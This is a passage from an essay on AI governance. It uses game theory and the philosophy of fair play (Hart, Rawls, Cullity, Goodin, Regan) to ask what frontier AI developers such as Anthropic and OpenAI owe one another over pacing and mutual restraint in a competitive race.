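In September the only unilateral item was verification, and everything that would slow Anthropic down was conditional. We should expect this from a developer in an assurance game that isn't yet confident in its rivals, but also from one in a prisoner's dilemma that would like the others to be bound. The evaluators slightly favor the assurance game reading, since they would make it harder for Anthropic to race in secret later.

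David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their own favor. This test would be unfair to one company alone, because a developer in an assurance game has good reason not to slow down without assurance that others will too. It is fairer to both together, because each had just heard the other agree. Even then, competition law may prevent them from coordinating, and Constantin reported that Amodei wanted the government to waive it for this purpose.

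### The exception for authoritarian states

Under Amodei's offer, developers in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slowed more, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. He was blunter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, where he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

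This describes two games. Anthropic presents itself as a player that would match restraint by OpenAI or Google. About Chinese developers, it says only that holding back while they race would be the worst outcome, which is P > S again. It is less clear whether Anthropic would hold back if they did. Amodei supports coordination with China, but Anthropic also maintains, in its account of how competition with China might look by 2028, that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. A developer that holds this view might accept a mutual slowdown that preserved the American lead but reject one that let China catch up.

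That makes it harder to give assurance in the other direction. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. If both sides insist on leading, the game between them is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, or even a deadlock, than the one Amodei's remarks about his American rivals suggest.

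The exception also depends on how bad it would be for China to lead. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and why we should assume that the United States would control an AI powerful enough to overcome those factors. If he is right, S is less terrible than Amodei thinks, and American developers could reasonably slow down by more than their lead. Amodei could reply that if we underestimate the danger, we may be unable to correct the mistake. That would justify some caution about China, but it wouldn't establish how much.

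### An accord and a delay

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, pointed out that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

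That is harsh on the audits, which could give rivals some information if anyone outside the companies saw the results. But none of these measures limits how fast a company may advance, so even a developer in a deadlock, which doesn't want a slowdown, could sign comfortably. The signatures are therefore almost no evidence of what the companies would do if their rivals held back. Talks on actual limits went on separately. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and OpenAI would probably struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

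The first restraint came at the end of November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

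*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the essay in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing six full weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. A commenter on the post said that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

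But Anthropic did not lose six full weeks, because its other research continued. Using a model of AI progress, the forecaster Eli Lifland got a median estimate that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait attracted less attention but would matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

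For a rival judging Anthropic's intentions, the commercial cost of the delay matters more than the lost progress in capabilities, and releasing a model later might cost the company a good deal of revenue. Still, a developer that intended to race might accept a few days' delay to gain a reputation for restraint, especially if it needed the time to secure its weights anyway. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, noted that Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising a record $81 billion. A cynic would say that the company slowed down once it had the money, but a defender would reply that it now had shareholders who could sell if they disliked the delay.

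The delay may end up revealing more about Anthropic's rivals than about Anthropic. From November to January, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX faced a leading competitor that was holding back, at least a little, and had said so publicly. A developer with assurance-game preferences should respond to that differently from one with prisoner's-dilemma preferences. A small, temporary delay by one company is a mild test, since each rival still has others to worry about. But a rival that responded with its own delay would give better evidence of its preferences than any of the replies in September, and one that hurried to exploit the six weeks would also give evidence of them.

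### What the skeptics say

The political scientist Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think his sincerity matters much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He concludes that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. By that standard OpenAI did better than Anthropic, although Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei.

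Anthropic's change of policy in February supports the charge that it can revise its commitments. The charge that it benefits from its own proposals is less damaging than it sounds. Mutual restraint is the best outcome for every player in an assurance game, so a sincere player's proposals should benefit that player too. An offer that hurt Anthropic even if everyone accepted it would be hard to believe. But it matters whether Anthropic would gain because everyone is safer or because the rules slow its rivals more than they slow Anthropic. Karpf suspects the latter, since Amodei wants governments to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

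Amodei's later proposals don't fit that suspicion well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits when they carelessly cause harm. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would usually ask for the opposite. But these are only requests, and they place no burden on Anthropic unless Congress agrees to them.

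Incumbents could also gain from slowing down for reasons largely unrelated to regulation. If every developer slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front, and Karpf thinks that Anthropic is currently winning. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to want a slowdown, which makes its willingness to keep one more credible. The developers behind it are the ones to worry about, because a slowdown would keep them behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, the leader would pause and the laggard would not. A joint slowdown might also save all the developers a great deal of money on chips, even if AI were harmless. Their willingness to slow down together therefore does not prove that they are worried about safety, and the public has reason to ask what they would do with the time.

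Karpf's objection to the evaluators is stronger. Banks have supervisors in their offices because the law requires it, under threat of heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites in, and who earn a fraction of what its engineers do, will sooner or later apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. If he is right, a developer planning to race could accept evaluators almost as easily as an honest one, and the best evidence from September would lose most of its value. Amodei can fairly answer that he has asked for a law making evaluators compulsory. Until there is one, rivals should give more weight to evaluators whom the company doesn't pay.

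Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations questions the companies' sincerity less than their freedom to slow down. He writes that they seem to see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That is an assurance problem, but his point about investors could make the label correct, because executives who would match a rival's restraint may work for shareholders who don't want them to. AI stocks fell in the week of Amodei's first essay, and forecasters expected spending on AI to reach as much as 2.5 percent of American economic output the following year.

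Anthropic's record share sale two months later suggests that investors will tolerate some talk of slowing down. But they bought the shares before Amodei announced the six-week delay, which is far shorter than the year or two that he has said could greatly reduce the risk.

Mowshowitz raises a different worry, about a motive other than greed. Amodei's theory is that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract recruits and customers. Amodei admits that this works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward better practices, and he thinks even the best safety practices are still far from adequate.

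A developer that believes its own lead makes everyone safer has a reason to keep racing even when its rivals hold back. Concern for the public may then make its T exceed its R, and a rival would find it no easier to trust than a developer motivated by money. Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a developer that is behind. If so, Anthropic could match a rival's slowdown without giving up its mission, even if that meant losing the lead.

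## What does fairness demand under each model?

A developer's preferences don't determine what it owes its rivals. It may owe them restraint even if it would rather race, and it may be entitled to race when they are racing, even if it would gladly hold back. When people object to a developer racing while others hold back, they usually mean that it is taking advantage of the others. Philosophers call the principle behind this complaint fair play.

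### The principle of fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955. When people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe the same restraint to them, not to whoever enforces the rules. Rawls added two conditions in sections 18 and 52 of *A Theory of Justice*. The arrangement must be just, or about as just as one can reasonably expect, and the person must have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. So a developer owes its rivals restraint as a matter of fair play only if the scheme is fair, the developer has accepted its benefits, and the others are doing their part.

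Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, thinks Rawls is too strict in requiring that the scheme be just. Even members of a criminal conspiracy can treat one another unfairly, and someone who gets a small share of a scheme's benefits may owe a small share of its burdens rather than none. On this view, a pacing agreement that favors the leader still binds the laggard, but the leader owes more. If the leader gets three-quarters of the benefit, it should bear three-quarters of the burden. The purpose of the agreement matters too. If developers slowed down mainly to save money on chips, their agreement would resemble a cartel, and a company that broke it might be unfair to the other members while helping its customers.

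It is harder to say when a developer has accepted the benefits. Protection from a catastrophe is what Simmons calls an open benefit, one that people can't avoid without great inconvenience. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbors who set up a public address system and give each resident a day to run it. He denied that a resident who has sometimes opened a window to listen therefore owes them a day, and Simmons agrees that merely receiving a benefit creates no debt. But Simmons contrasts this listener with Jones, who opposes the digging of a neighborhood well, refuses to pay for it, and then fetches water from it every night. Jones owes his share even though he never consented to the scheme. Simmons thinks people can accept an open benefit too, but only if they take it willingly, know that it comes from other people's cooperation, and believe that it is worth their share of the burden.

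A developer that has publicly called for pacing can hardly deny that it thinks pacing is worth the sacrifice, though one that has always opposed pacing can. But a developer that races while its rivals hold back gains both safety and customers who would otherwise have bought the models its rivals delayed. Nobody forces it to make those sales, so in this respect it is more like Jones at the well than Nozick's listener.

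Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, drops the requirement that the benefit be accepted. In his example, pollution from fishing boats has begun to hurt the catch on a lake. Every fisherman but one agrees to stop polluting and help clean up. The holdout says that he never asked for cleaner water and is only doing what he did before. Cullity thinks he is being unfair, because cleaner water is worth the effort and he gets it only because the others recognized this and did their part, while he excuses himself from doing his. But benefactors can't demand payment from everyone they help. If elves repaired your shoes overnight and left an invoice, you could refuse to pay, because nearly everyone would be worse off if we all had to pay for services we hadn't ordered. The fishermen's demand passes this test, and so would a demand for restraint in a race that endangers nearly everyone.

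Rawls worried that if citizens had to support just institutions only when they had accepted the benefits, they might wonder whether their neighbors considered themselves bound, and assurance would be harder to get. He therefore gave citizens a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they had accepted anything. Developers can reduce the same doubt by making promises. Rawls treats promise-keeping as a special case of fair play, since anyone who makes a promise uses a practice that benefits everybody and works only if people keep their word. A company that freely promises to slow down if its rivals do must therefore do so once they have, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Its rivals have a right to complain if it races instead, even if its promise was poor evidence of what it would do.

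### Four cases

Suppose again that A and B each get R = 4 when both restrain and P = 2 when both race, and that a developer that restrains alone gets S = 0. One that races alone gets T = 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and T = 3 in the assurance game. The table describes A's position if the scheme is fair and A has accepted any benefits from it.

| Case | Does A have a fair-play duty? | What restraint costs A | Is A free-riding if it races? |
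|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no working scheme | No | 2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma, working scheme | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Assurance game, no assurance | Not if B races; disputed if B restrains unseen | 2 if B races; if B restrains, A gains 1 | Not if B races; not knowingly if B restrains |
| Assurance game, with assurance | Yes | Nothing; A gains 1 | Yes, but at its own expense |

In a prisoner's dilemma without a working scheme, B is racing too, so A isn't taking advantage of any restraint by B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls this a free rider problem without any free-riding. It raises the possibility that people could bring about a catastrophe this way without anyone having done wrong, but argues that real cases probably aren't like that. If the Easter Islanders destroyed their civilization by using up its resources, as one popular theory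 has it, then the last generation had a complaint against the earlier ones. Two racing developers may have no complaint against each other, but most of the people they endanger aren't racing, and the duty not to endanger those people doesn't come from fair play.

When a scheme of mutual restraint is working in a prisoner's dilemma, developer A gets 4 but could get 5 by racing, so it gives up 1 by holding back. If racing alone carried a penalty of more than 1, A would give up nothing by holding back. Fairness therefore requires the largest sacrifice from developers where enforcement is weakest.

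(A developer in a deadlock owes nothing under this principle, since it does better when everyone races than when everyone restrains. Companies thus have a motive to exaggerate how much a slowdown would cost them.)

In an assurance game where A is assured that B will hold back, A's duty is to hold back too, which it would do without a duty because restraint gives it 4 and racing alone gives it 3. But payoffs can change. If a technical breakthrough raised the value of racing alone from 3 to 5, A would be in a prisoner's dilemma with a working scheme of restraint, and it would have to give up the higher payoff to show B the restraint it owed. So B has reason to care whether A has been holding back out of fairness or only because restraint had the higher payoff.

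### Does a lone racer exploit its rivals?

We usually assume that a free rider gains by free riding. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does gain, because it gets 5 by racing alone, compared with 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. In the assurance game, A gets only 3 by racing alone. It still benefits from B's restraint, since it would get 2 if both raced, but it would get 4 if it restrained too.

Whether a lone racer in an assurance game is free-riding depends on the definition, and Cullity distinguishes three. In game theory, a free rider serves its own interests by not contributing. The lone racer harms its own interests, so it isn't a free rider in this sense. In economics, a free rider fails to pay for a public good that was worth paying for, so the lone racer qualifies. In moral philosophy, the question is whether its behavior is unfair. Cullity's standard example is a passenger who doesn't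 buy a ticket on a bus system that relies on honesty. She gives herself a privilege that she depends on other passengers not taking. In an assurance game, racing alone leaves a developer worse off than joining the others in restraint, so it is puzzling why a developer would want that privilege.

If a developer in an assurance game races while its rival holds back, the most likely explanation is that it didn't know the rival was holding back or didn't trust it to continue. It may instead have misjudged its own payoffs. Neither explanation involves exploitation, so racing is weaker evidence of bad faith here than in a prisoner's dilemma where the developer knows its rival is holding back.

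But companies may care about beating their rivals as well as about their own results. In the assurance game, a lone racer gets 3 and its rival gets 0. If A valued each point of its lead at more than a third of a point of its own payoff, racing alone would be worth more to A than the 4 it gets when both hold back, and it would race even if it were sure that B would hold back. That would be exploitation, but it would also mean that A had the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma all along. So outsiders who infer an assurance game from A's profits alone should be cautious.

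Recklessness is more of a problem for the argument. Suppose A hasn't bothered to study the danger, and so believes that racing alone would bring it 5 when the true figure is 3. A then intends to profit from B's restraint and fails. Cullity remarks that if a fare-dodger is later run over by a bus, this doesn't make dodging the fare justifiable. Similarly, A's bad luck or bad judgment doesn't excuse it.

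A developer may act unfairly even if it doesn't hope to gain anything. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that people who fail to help in a rescue treat the helpers unfairly if they are culpably unresponsive to the moral reasons for helping and leave the helpers a heavier load. A developer that raced because it couldn't be bothered to read its rivals' audits would fit this description fairly well, but one that read them carefully and still had doubts would not. So if the race is an assurance game, we can usually infer that no developer is exploiting the others, but not that no developer is treating them unfairly.

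In both games, free-riding may also be the lesser complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the complaint that someone has made us worse off from the complaint that someone has claimed a privilege that relies on others not claiming it. Dodging a bus fare hurts nobody noticeably, so we need the second complaint to explain what is wrong with it. But when A races alone, B's payoff falls from 4 to 0, so B can make the first complaint whether or not A came out ahead.

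### What rivals do and what one can expect

In Hart's version of fair play, A has to hold back if B has been holding back. One could instead require A to hold back if it can reasonably expect B to do so. The two versions differ when B is holding back but A has no good evidence of it, or when A has excellent evidence that B is holding back but B is not.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* discusses a similar problem in criminal justice. Officials may follow every proper procedure and still imprison an innocent person. In Derek Parfit's terms, one might say the officials met their evidence-relative duties but violated their fact-relative ones. A developer that races on good but misleading evidence about its rival is in much the same position.

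Only the expectation-conditional duty can guide a developer at the moment of choice, because the developer may not learn for months what its rivals are doing now. The conduct-conditional duty is still useful afterward, for working out who owes what to whom. In another of Cullity's examples, a man moves to a town where leaving your shoes outside amounts to asking someone to repair them, and he leaves his out without knowing this. Cullity thinks it would be unfair of him to refuse to pay for the repair, even though his mistake was innocent. Similarly, suppose a developer races for three months in the honest belief that its rival is racing too, then discovers that the rival was holding back. The developer may deserve no blame, but it has something to make up for, perhaps by holding back for longer in the next round.

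Simmons would probably disagree, since he thinks people accept an open benefit only if they understand that it comes from others' cooperation. Cullity's view seems to fit AI developers better. If ignorance removed the obligation, a developer that knew less about its rivals would owe less, which would give it a reason to avoid learning about them.

If fairness can ask A for an expected sacrifice, A's duty to restrain in the assurance game can begin below the assurance threshold, which in this example is two-thirds confidence that the rival will restrain. At that threshold restraint no longer lowers A's expected payoff, so a duty that began there would never ask A for an expected sacrifice. Suppose fairness can ask a developer to give up as much as 1.1 in expected payoff, and let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint lowers A's expected payoff by 2 − q in the prisoner's dilemma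 and by 2 − 3q in the assurance game. The duty would therefore begin at 90 percent confidence in the prisoner's dilemma and at only 30 percent in the assurance game.

A 30 percent chance that the rival is restraining is too low for a duty of fair play, though, because the rival is then probably racing, which would mean A was making a sacrifice for a scheme that didn't exist. A may have good reasons to take that chance, such as hoping to start a scheme, but it wouldn't be reciprocating. A more plausible rule is that the rival must be more likely than not to be restraining *and* the expected sacrifice must be tolerable. With these numbers, that rule raises the threshold to 50 percent in the assurance game and leaves it at 90 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. The exact figures depend on the arbitrary limit of 1.1, but with any fixed limit on the sacrifice, A needs stronger evidence of the rival's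 restraint in the prisoner's dilemma.

The principle of fair play doesn't specify who has the burden of proof, but Rawls offers two hints. He describes people as tempted to stop contributing when they believe, "or with reason suspect", that others have stopped, which suggests that a suspicion needs grounds. He also thinks that respect for other people includes being ready to give them reasons for actions that materially affect their interests. By that standard, a developer that leaves a scheme owes the others a good-faith explanation.

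The burden of proof on each side may depend on how far the scheme has progressed. Before anyone has slowed down, those who want A to hold back should give it reason to think the others will too. After a year of successful pacing, a developer that wants to leave should present its grounds for suspicion. At either stage, each developer should supply the evidence about its own conduct, because it can do so far more easily than its rivals can.

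Which game the developers are in also affects how much credit their doubts about each other deserve. Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that when a thousand people share a project, each "seeks a pretext" to leave the trouble and expense to the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by defecting, so it can use suspicion of the others as a pretext. In an assurance game, a developer loses by leaving a scheme that works, so its doubts are more likely to be sincere, though they can still be careless.

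### Taking up the slack

Suppose five developers agree to provide 100 researchers for a joint safety project, 20 each, and one withdraws. Do the other four each owe 20 researchers or 25?

The philosopher Liam Murphy would say 20. In his view, everyone in a position to help has a duty to do so, but only to do their fair share of what the whole group ought to do, and other people's failures don't increase that share. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, also considers agents who could avert a harm by acting together and can divide the responsibility fairly. Miller would likewise limit what justice requires of the four. Unlike a storm or a fallen tree, the company that withdrew is a moral agent, and it remains responsible for its missing researchers.

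In the usual test case, from the philosopher Peter Singer, ten children are drowning in a pond, and nine of the ten adults on the shore walk away. The tenth could save all the children, and it seems monstrous to say that this adult may save one and go home. Murphy and Miller don't quite say so. Murphy allows that some special emergencies may fall outside his principle, and Miller thinks the tenth adult would have a humanitarian duty to save the others, though not a duty of justice.

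Kugelberg and Stemplowska argue that Murphy's limit faces problems even on its own terms, because it fixes everyone's share at a particular moment. If the adults reach the pond one by one, there is no obvious moment to choose. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, the other nine would still seem to have a duty to save one child each, even though no children are left in the water. If Murphy replies that their duties disappear, he accepts that a person's share depends on what others have done, and it is then hard to explain why that share can fall but never rise.

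The philosopher Anja Karnein accepts that it is unfair when people have to take up the slack for others, and that the shirkers remain responsible. But she argues that what we owe to people in danger is separate from our relationship to others who should be helping them. Stemplowska similarly defends a duty to take up the slack when people in dire need depend on it. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* agrees, and adds that the shirkers commit two wrongs, one against those they fail to help and another, which it calls "burden dumping", against those who do their work for them.

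These replies are convincing where public safety is at stake, because the people in danger didn't choose which company would withdraw. If the four remaining developers can manage it, each should provide 25 researchers, and each has a claim against the fifth for the extra five. In an assurance game, they may also need that claim because each must now wonder whether the other three will withdraw too.

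Developers would find it much harder to make up for another developer's lack of restraint than for its missing resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes contributing resources to a common good from limiting one's own behavior to prevent a common harm. Other companies can replace missing researchers. But if the danger depends on the most capable model in the world, four developers that slow down twice as much do nothing to offset a fifth that keeps racing, and may help it win. Murphy's limit still doesn't give the four general permission to join the race. He applies it to duties to help, and contrasts these with duties not to harm, which each of us has as an individual whatever other people do.

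### When restraint needs a minimum number

In a 1964 essay, Rawls limited the fair-play principle to schemes that need everyone, or nearly everyone, to cooperate. Simmons rejects this restriction. Suppose a community bans evening lawn watering to preserve water pressure, though the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. Simmons says the rule is inefficient, but a resident who waters while his neighbors obey is just as unfair to them.

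Suppose there are five developers, and restraint works only if at least four of them hold back. If it works, each developer that holds back gets 4, and one that races gets T. If it fails, each developer that races gets 2, and each that holds back gets 0. The payoff to developer A then depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four hold back.

| Others restraining | A restrains | A races (prisoner's dilemma) | A races (assurance game) |
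|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

If two or fewer of the others restrain themselves, A has no fair-play duty in either game. Those who do may be making a real sacrifice, but A gets nothing from it and would waste its effort by joining them.

If three others restrain, the scheme fails without A and works with it. A can't free-ride, because racing would destroy the benefit it wanted to take. It also wouldn't want to, since it gets 4 by restraining and 2 by racing, even with the same payoffs that made racing dominant when there were only two developers. This changes the verdict on a prisoner's dilemma without a working scheme, because restraint is now in A's interest even before we consider fairness. Both Cullity and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out that free rider problems needn't be prisoner's dilemmas. This one isn't, because A's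 best choice depends on how many others cooperate.

The two games differ only when all four of the others restrain, in which case the scheme works without A. A would then lose 1 by racing in the assurance game but gain 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the others would still get 4 each. Racing in the prisoner's dilemma would be pure free-riding, and since it wouldn't harm the others, the objection to it has to be that it is unfair. A can't justify racing by saying that the scheme can spare one developer, because each of the others could say the same, and the scheme would fail if two developers acted on it. It would be fair for the five to take turns racing or draw lots for the spare place, but not for A to just take it.

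A minimum number also changes the effect of assurance. Suppose A thinks that each of the other four is equally likely to restrain, independently of the rest. In the assurance game, A does better to restrain whenever that likelihood is above about 64 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better to restrain only if it is between about 75 and 85 percent. Below that range, the scheme is too likely to fail even if A restrains, and above it, the scheme is likely enough to succeed without A. Stronger evidence that its rivals will restrain can therefore give a developer in a prisoner's dilemma a reason to race, and then only a penalty or a sense of fairness will stop it. More assurance never has this effect in an assurance game.

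Once one developer has taken the spare place, each of the other four is indispensable, and its payoff would fall from 4 to 2 if it left. Murphy could correctly say that their fair shares haven't grown, but if any of them now fails to do its share, the scheme is ruined for everybody. Each therefore has reasons of both fairness and self-interest to stay.

If restraint works only when all five developers take part, none can free-ride. A developer that races alone makes the scheme fail and gets 2, the same as if everyone had raced, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The other four cannot make up for its absence, as if saving even one of the children in the pond took all ten adults. A developer that breaks the scheme leaves the others with 0 each, when they could have had 2 by racing. They can accuse it of wasting their sacrifice, and perhaps of much worse, but not of profiting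 from it.

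## What does a developer owe while assurance is missing?

Fair play doesn't require a developer to hold back while all its rivals race. In an assurance game, though, the rivals may be racing only because they expect everyone else to. In the game with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, A should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will. If each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will hold back, both race and get 2, and each can honestly say that it would rather both had held back.

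Doubt about B explains why A races, but not why A would refuse an audit or tell reporters that a race is inevitable. Choices like these add to the doubt on both sides. So A may have no duty to hold back while it lacks assurance about B, but it still has a duty to help provide assurance. Hobbes made a similar distinction in *Leviathan*. He thought the laws of nature always oblige people to want everyone to follow them, but oblige people to act on them only when it is safe. His first law requires people to seek peace as long as they have any hope of getting it.

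### When other people's unwillingness is an excuse

Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions also requires us to help establish just arrangements before a working scheme exists, at least when doing so isn't too great a burden on us.

The condition that A's loss not be too great is fairly easy to meet here. Mutual restraint is worth 2 more to A than mutual racing. Suppose that letting in inspectors lowers A's payoff by 0.5. If this raises the chance of mutual restraint by more than 25 percentage points, A comes out ahead. If it raises the chance by only 10 points, A loses 0.3 on balance. Rawls didn't say how much loss is too much, but someone who calls the race a threat to humanity can hardly claim that any loss is.

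In *Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?* (2012), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that other people's unwillingness to act excuses only someone who would have acted if they had been willing. Suppose two bystanders could lift a beam off an injured man together, but neither could do it alone. Neither wants to help, and each correctly points out that trying would be useless because the other won't. If this were a good excuse, nobody would be to blame for leaving the man there, although the two could easily have saved him.

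By this test, one developer can have an excuse for racing while another does not. A developer with assurance-game preferences has the excuse, because it would have held back if its rivals had been ready to. A developer with prisoner's-dilemma preferences would have raced anyway, so its rivals' racing is not the reason for its own. A company that says it is in a prisoner's dilemma therefore can't use this excuse. It can still argue that holding back alone would be too great a burden, since S is 0 in both games, but that argument is about how much one company should have to bear and doesn't excuse its unwillingness to hold back with the others.

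The two bystanders could both meet Goodin's condition and still leave the man under the beam. Each might be willing to lift if the other is, but wait for the other to move first.

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980) shows that two people can miss the best outcome even when neither is selfish. In his example, Whiff and Poof each have a button. If both push, the world is better off by 10 units. If neither pushes, it is better off by 6, and if only one pushes, by 0. When Whiff doesn't push, the best thing Poof can do is not push either, and the same is true the other way round. Each can therefore do what has the best consequences, given what the other does, while together they end up 4 units short of the best outcome. This is an assurance game with a threshold of 37.5 percent, meaning that pushing is the better choice for each player only if the other is more than 37.5 percent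 likely to push.

Regan then proved that no moral theory can guarantee the best joint result if it evaluates only the act each person performs. He proposed that each person should work with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best results possible given what the noncooperators do. This requires people to find out who else is willing to cooperate and to let others find out whether they are. On Regan's view, someone who doesn't try to find out has done something wrong, even if their final choice was the best reply to everyone else's.

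Frontier developers have no body that decides for all of them. Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), thinks that such a loose collection of agents can't have duties of its own. But she thinks each member can have a duty to take steps toward forming a group that could act, and to respond to the steps that others take. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), is more willing to say that people can hold a duty jointly without first forming an organization. Neither view permits a developer to wait quietly for the others, but they assign blame differently. If Schwenkenbecher is right, five racing developers may be jointly at fault for the race, whereas on Collins's view each answers for the steps it failed to take.

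### Stating conditions in advance

A developer that would slow down under some conditions should tell the others what they are. Suppose developers A and B would each slow down if at least one other developer did, C if at least two others did, D if at least three did, and E only if all four did. None of them will go first, so all five race. If all five slowed down together, every developer's condition would be met, but they can't know this while each keeps its condition to itself.

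The example also shows that the scheme depends most on A, the most willing developer. If E turns out to have been bluffing and races, the other four still have enough partners to continue. If A races, E drops out, then D, then C, and then B, which has nobody left to join. A developer that has been calling for restraint should therefore be especially careful to keep its word.

A useful condition is one that rivals can satisfy and outsiders can check. In a passage that Lifland quotes from the November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This may well be sincere, but the condition depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, so a rival can do nothing to satisfy it and can't tell how close Anthropic is to stopping. "We would slow down if others did" is a little better, though it leaves open which others, by how much and for how long.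 And a company that sets a condition its rivals will plainly never agree to can sound willing to slow down without any risk of having to do it.

Researchers, like companies, can set conditions. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* explores whether researchers at frontier developers might pledge to pause their work conditionally, at some personal risk. They wouldn't have to wait for a board to act, and their pledge might make the company's own promise easier to believe, because the company would find it hard to race without the researchers who had signed.

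### Inspection, prediction and a first step

Goodin's excuse rests on what a developer would have done, which nobody can observe. A developer that claims the excuse but refuses inspection is asking others to take its word for this. Its refusal may also contribute to the racing it complains about, since rivals who can't see what it is doing have more reason to race. A developer therefore has reason to accept evaluators even before its rivals do. It may reasonably keep trade secrets from competitors, but that is a better reason to choose independent evaluators and limit what they pass on than to refuse all inspection.

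Developers should also be careful about predicting a race, because the prediction can help cause one. Suppose B is 70 percent sure that A will hold back. B expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it restrains. Then A's chief executive declares that a race is inevitable, and B's confidence falls to 60 percent. B now expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. A races in response, and the prediction appears to have been correct.

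The name people give the game can have a similar effect. 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Axios coverage, describes the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but anyone who slows down alone risks losing. That description fits an assurance game equally well, but readers who trust the label will assume that a company would race even if its rivals stopped.

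In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under two names, and more of them cooperated in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game." The difference disappeared when one player moved after seeing the other's choice. The name therefore seems to have changed what people expected of each other more than what they wanted.

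Still, a developer that expects a race shouldn't pretend to be hopeful. It can say that it expects one, as long as it also says what would change its mind and acknowledges that its own conduct is one of the causes. For example, it could say, "We will race unless two of our competitors accept an audit by March," so that competitors know what they could do to change the outcome.

A limited first step is the most expensive of these duties, though it can cost much less than full restraint. Treat the payoffs as yearly rates and suppose both developers are racing. A pauses alone for part of a year. Its rival then either joins it for the rest of the year or carries on racing, in which case A races again too. If the pause takes up a fraction f of the year, A breaks even when the chance that its rival joins is

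f / (1 − f).

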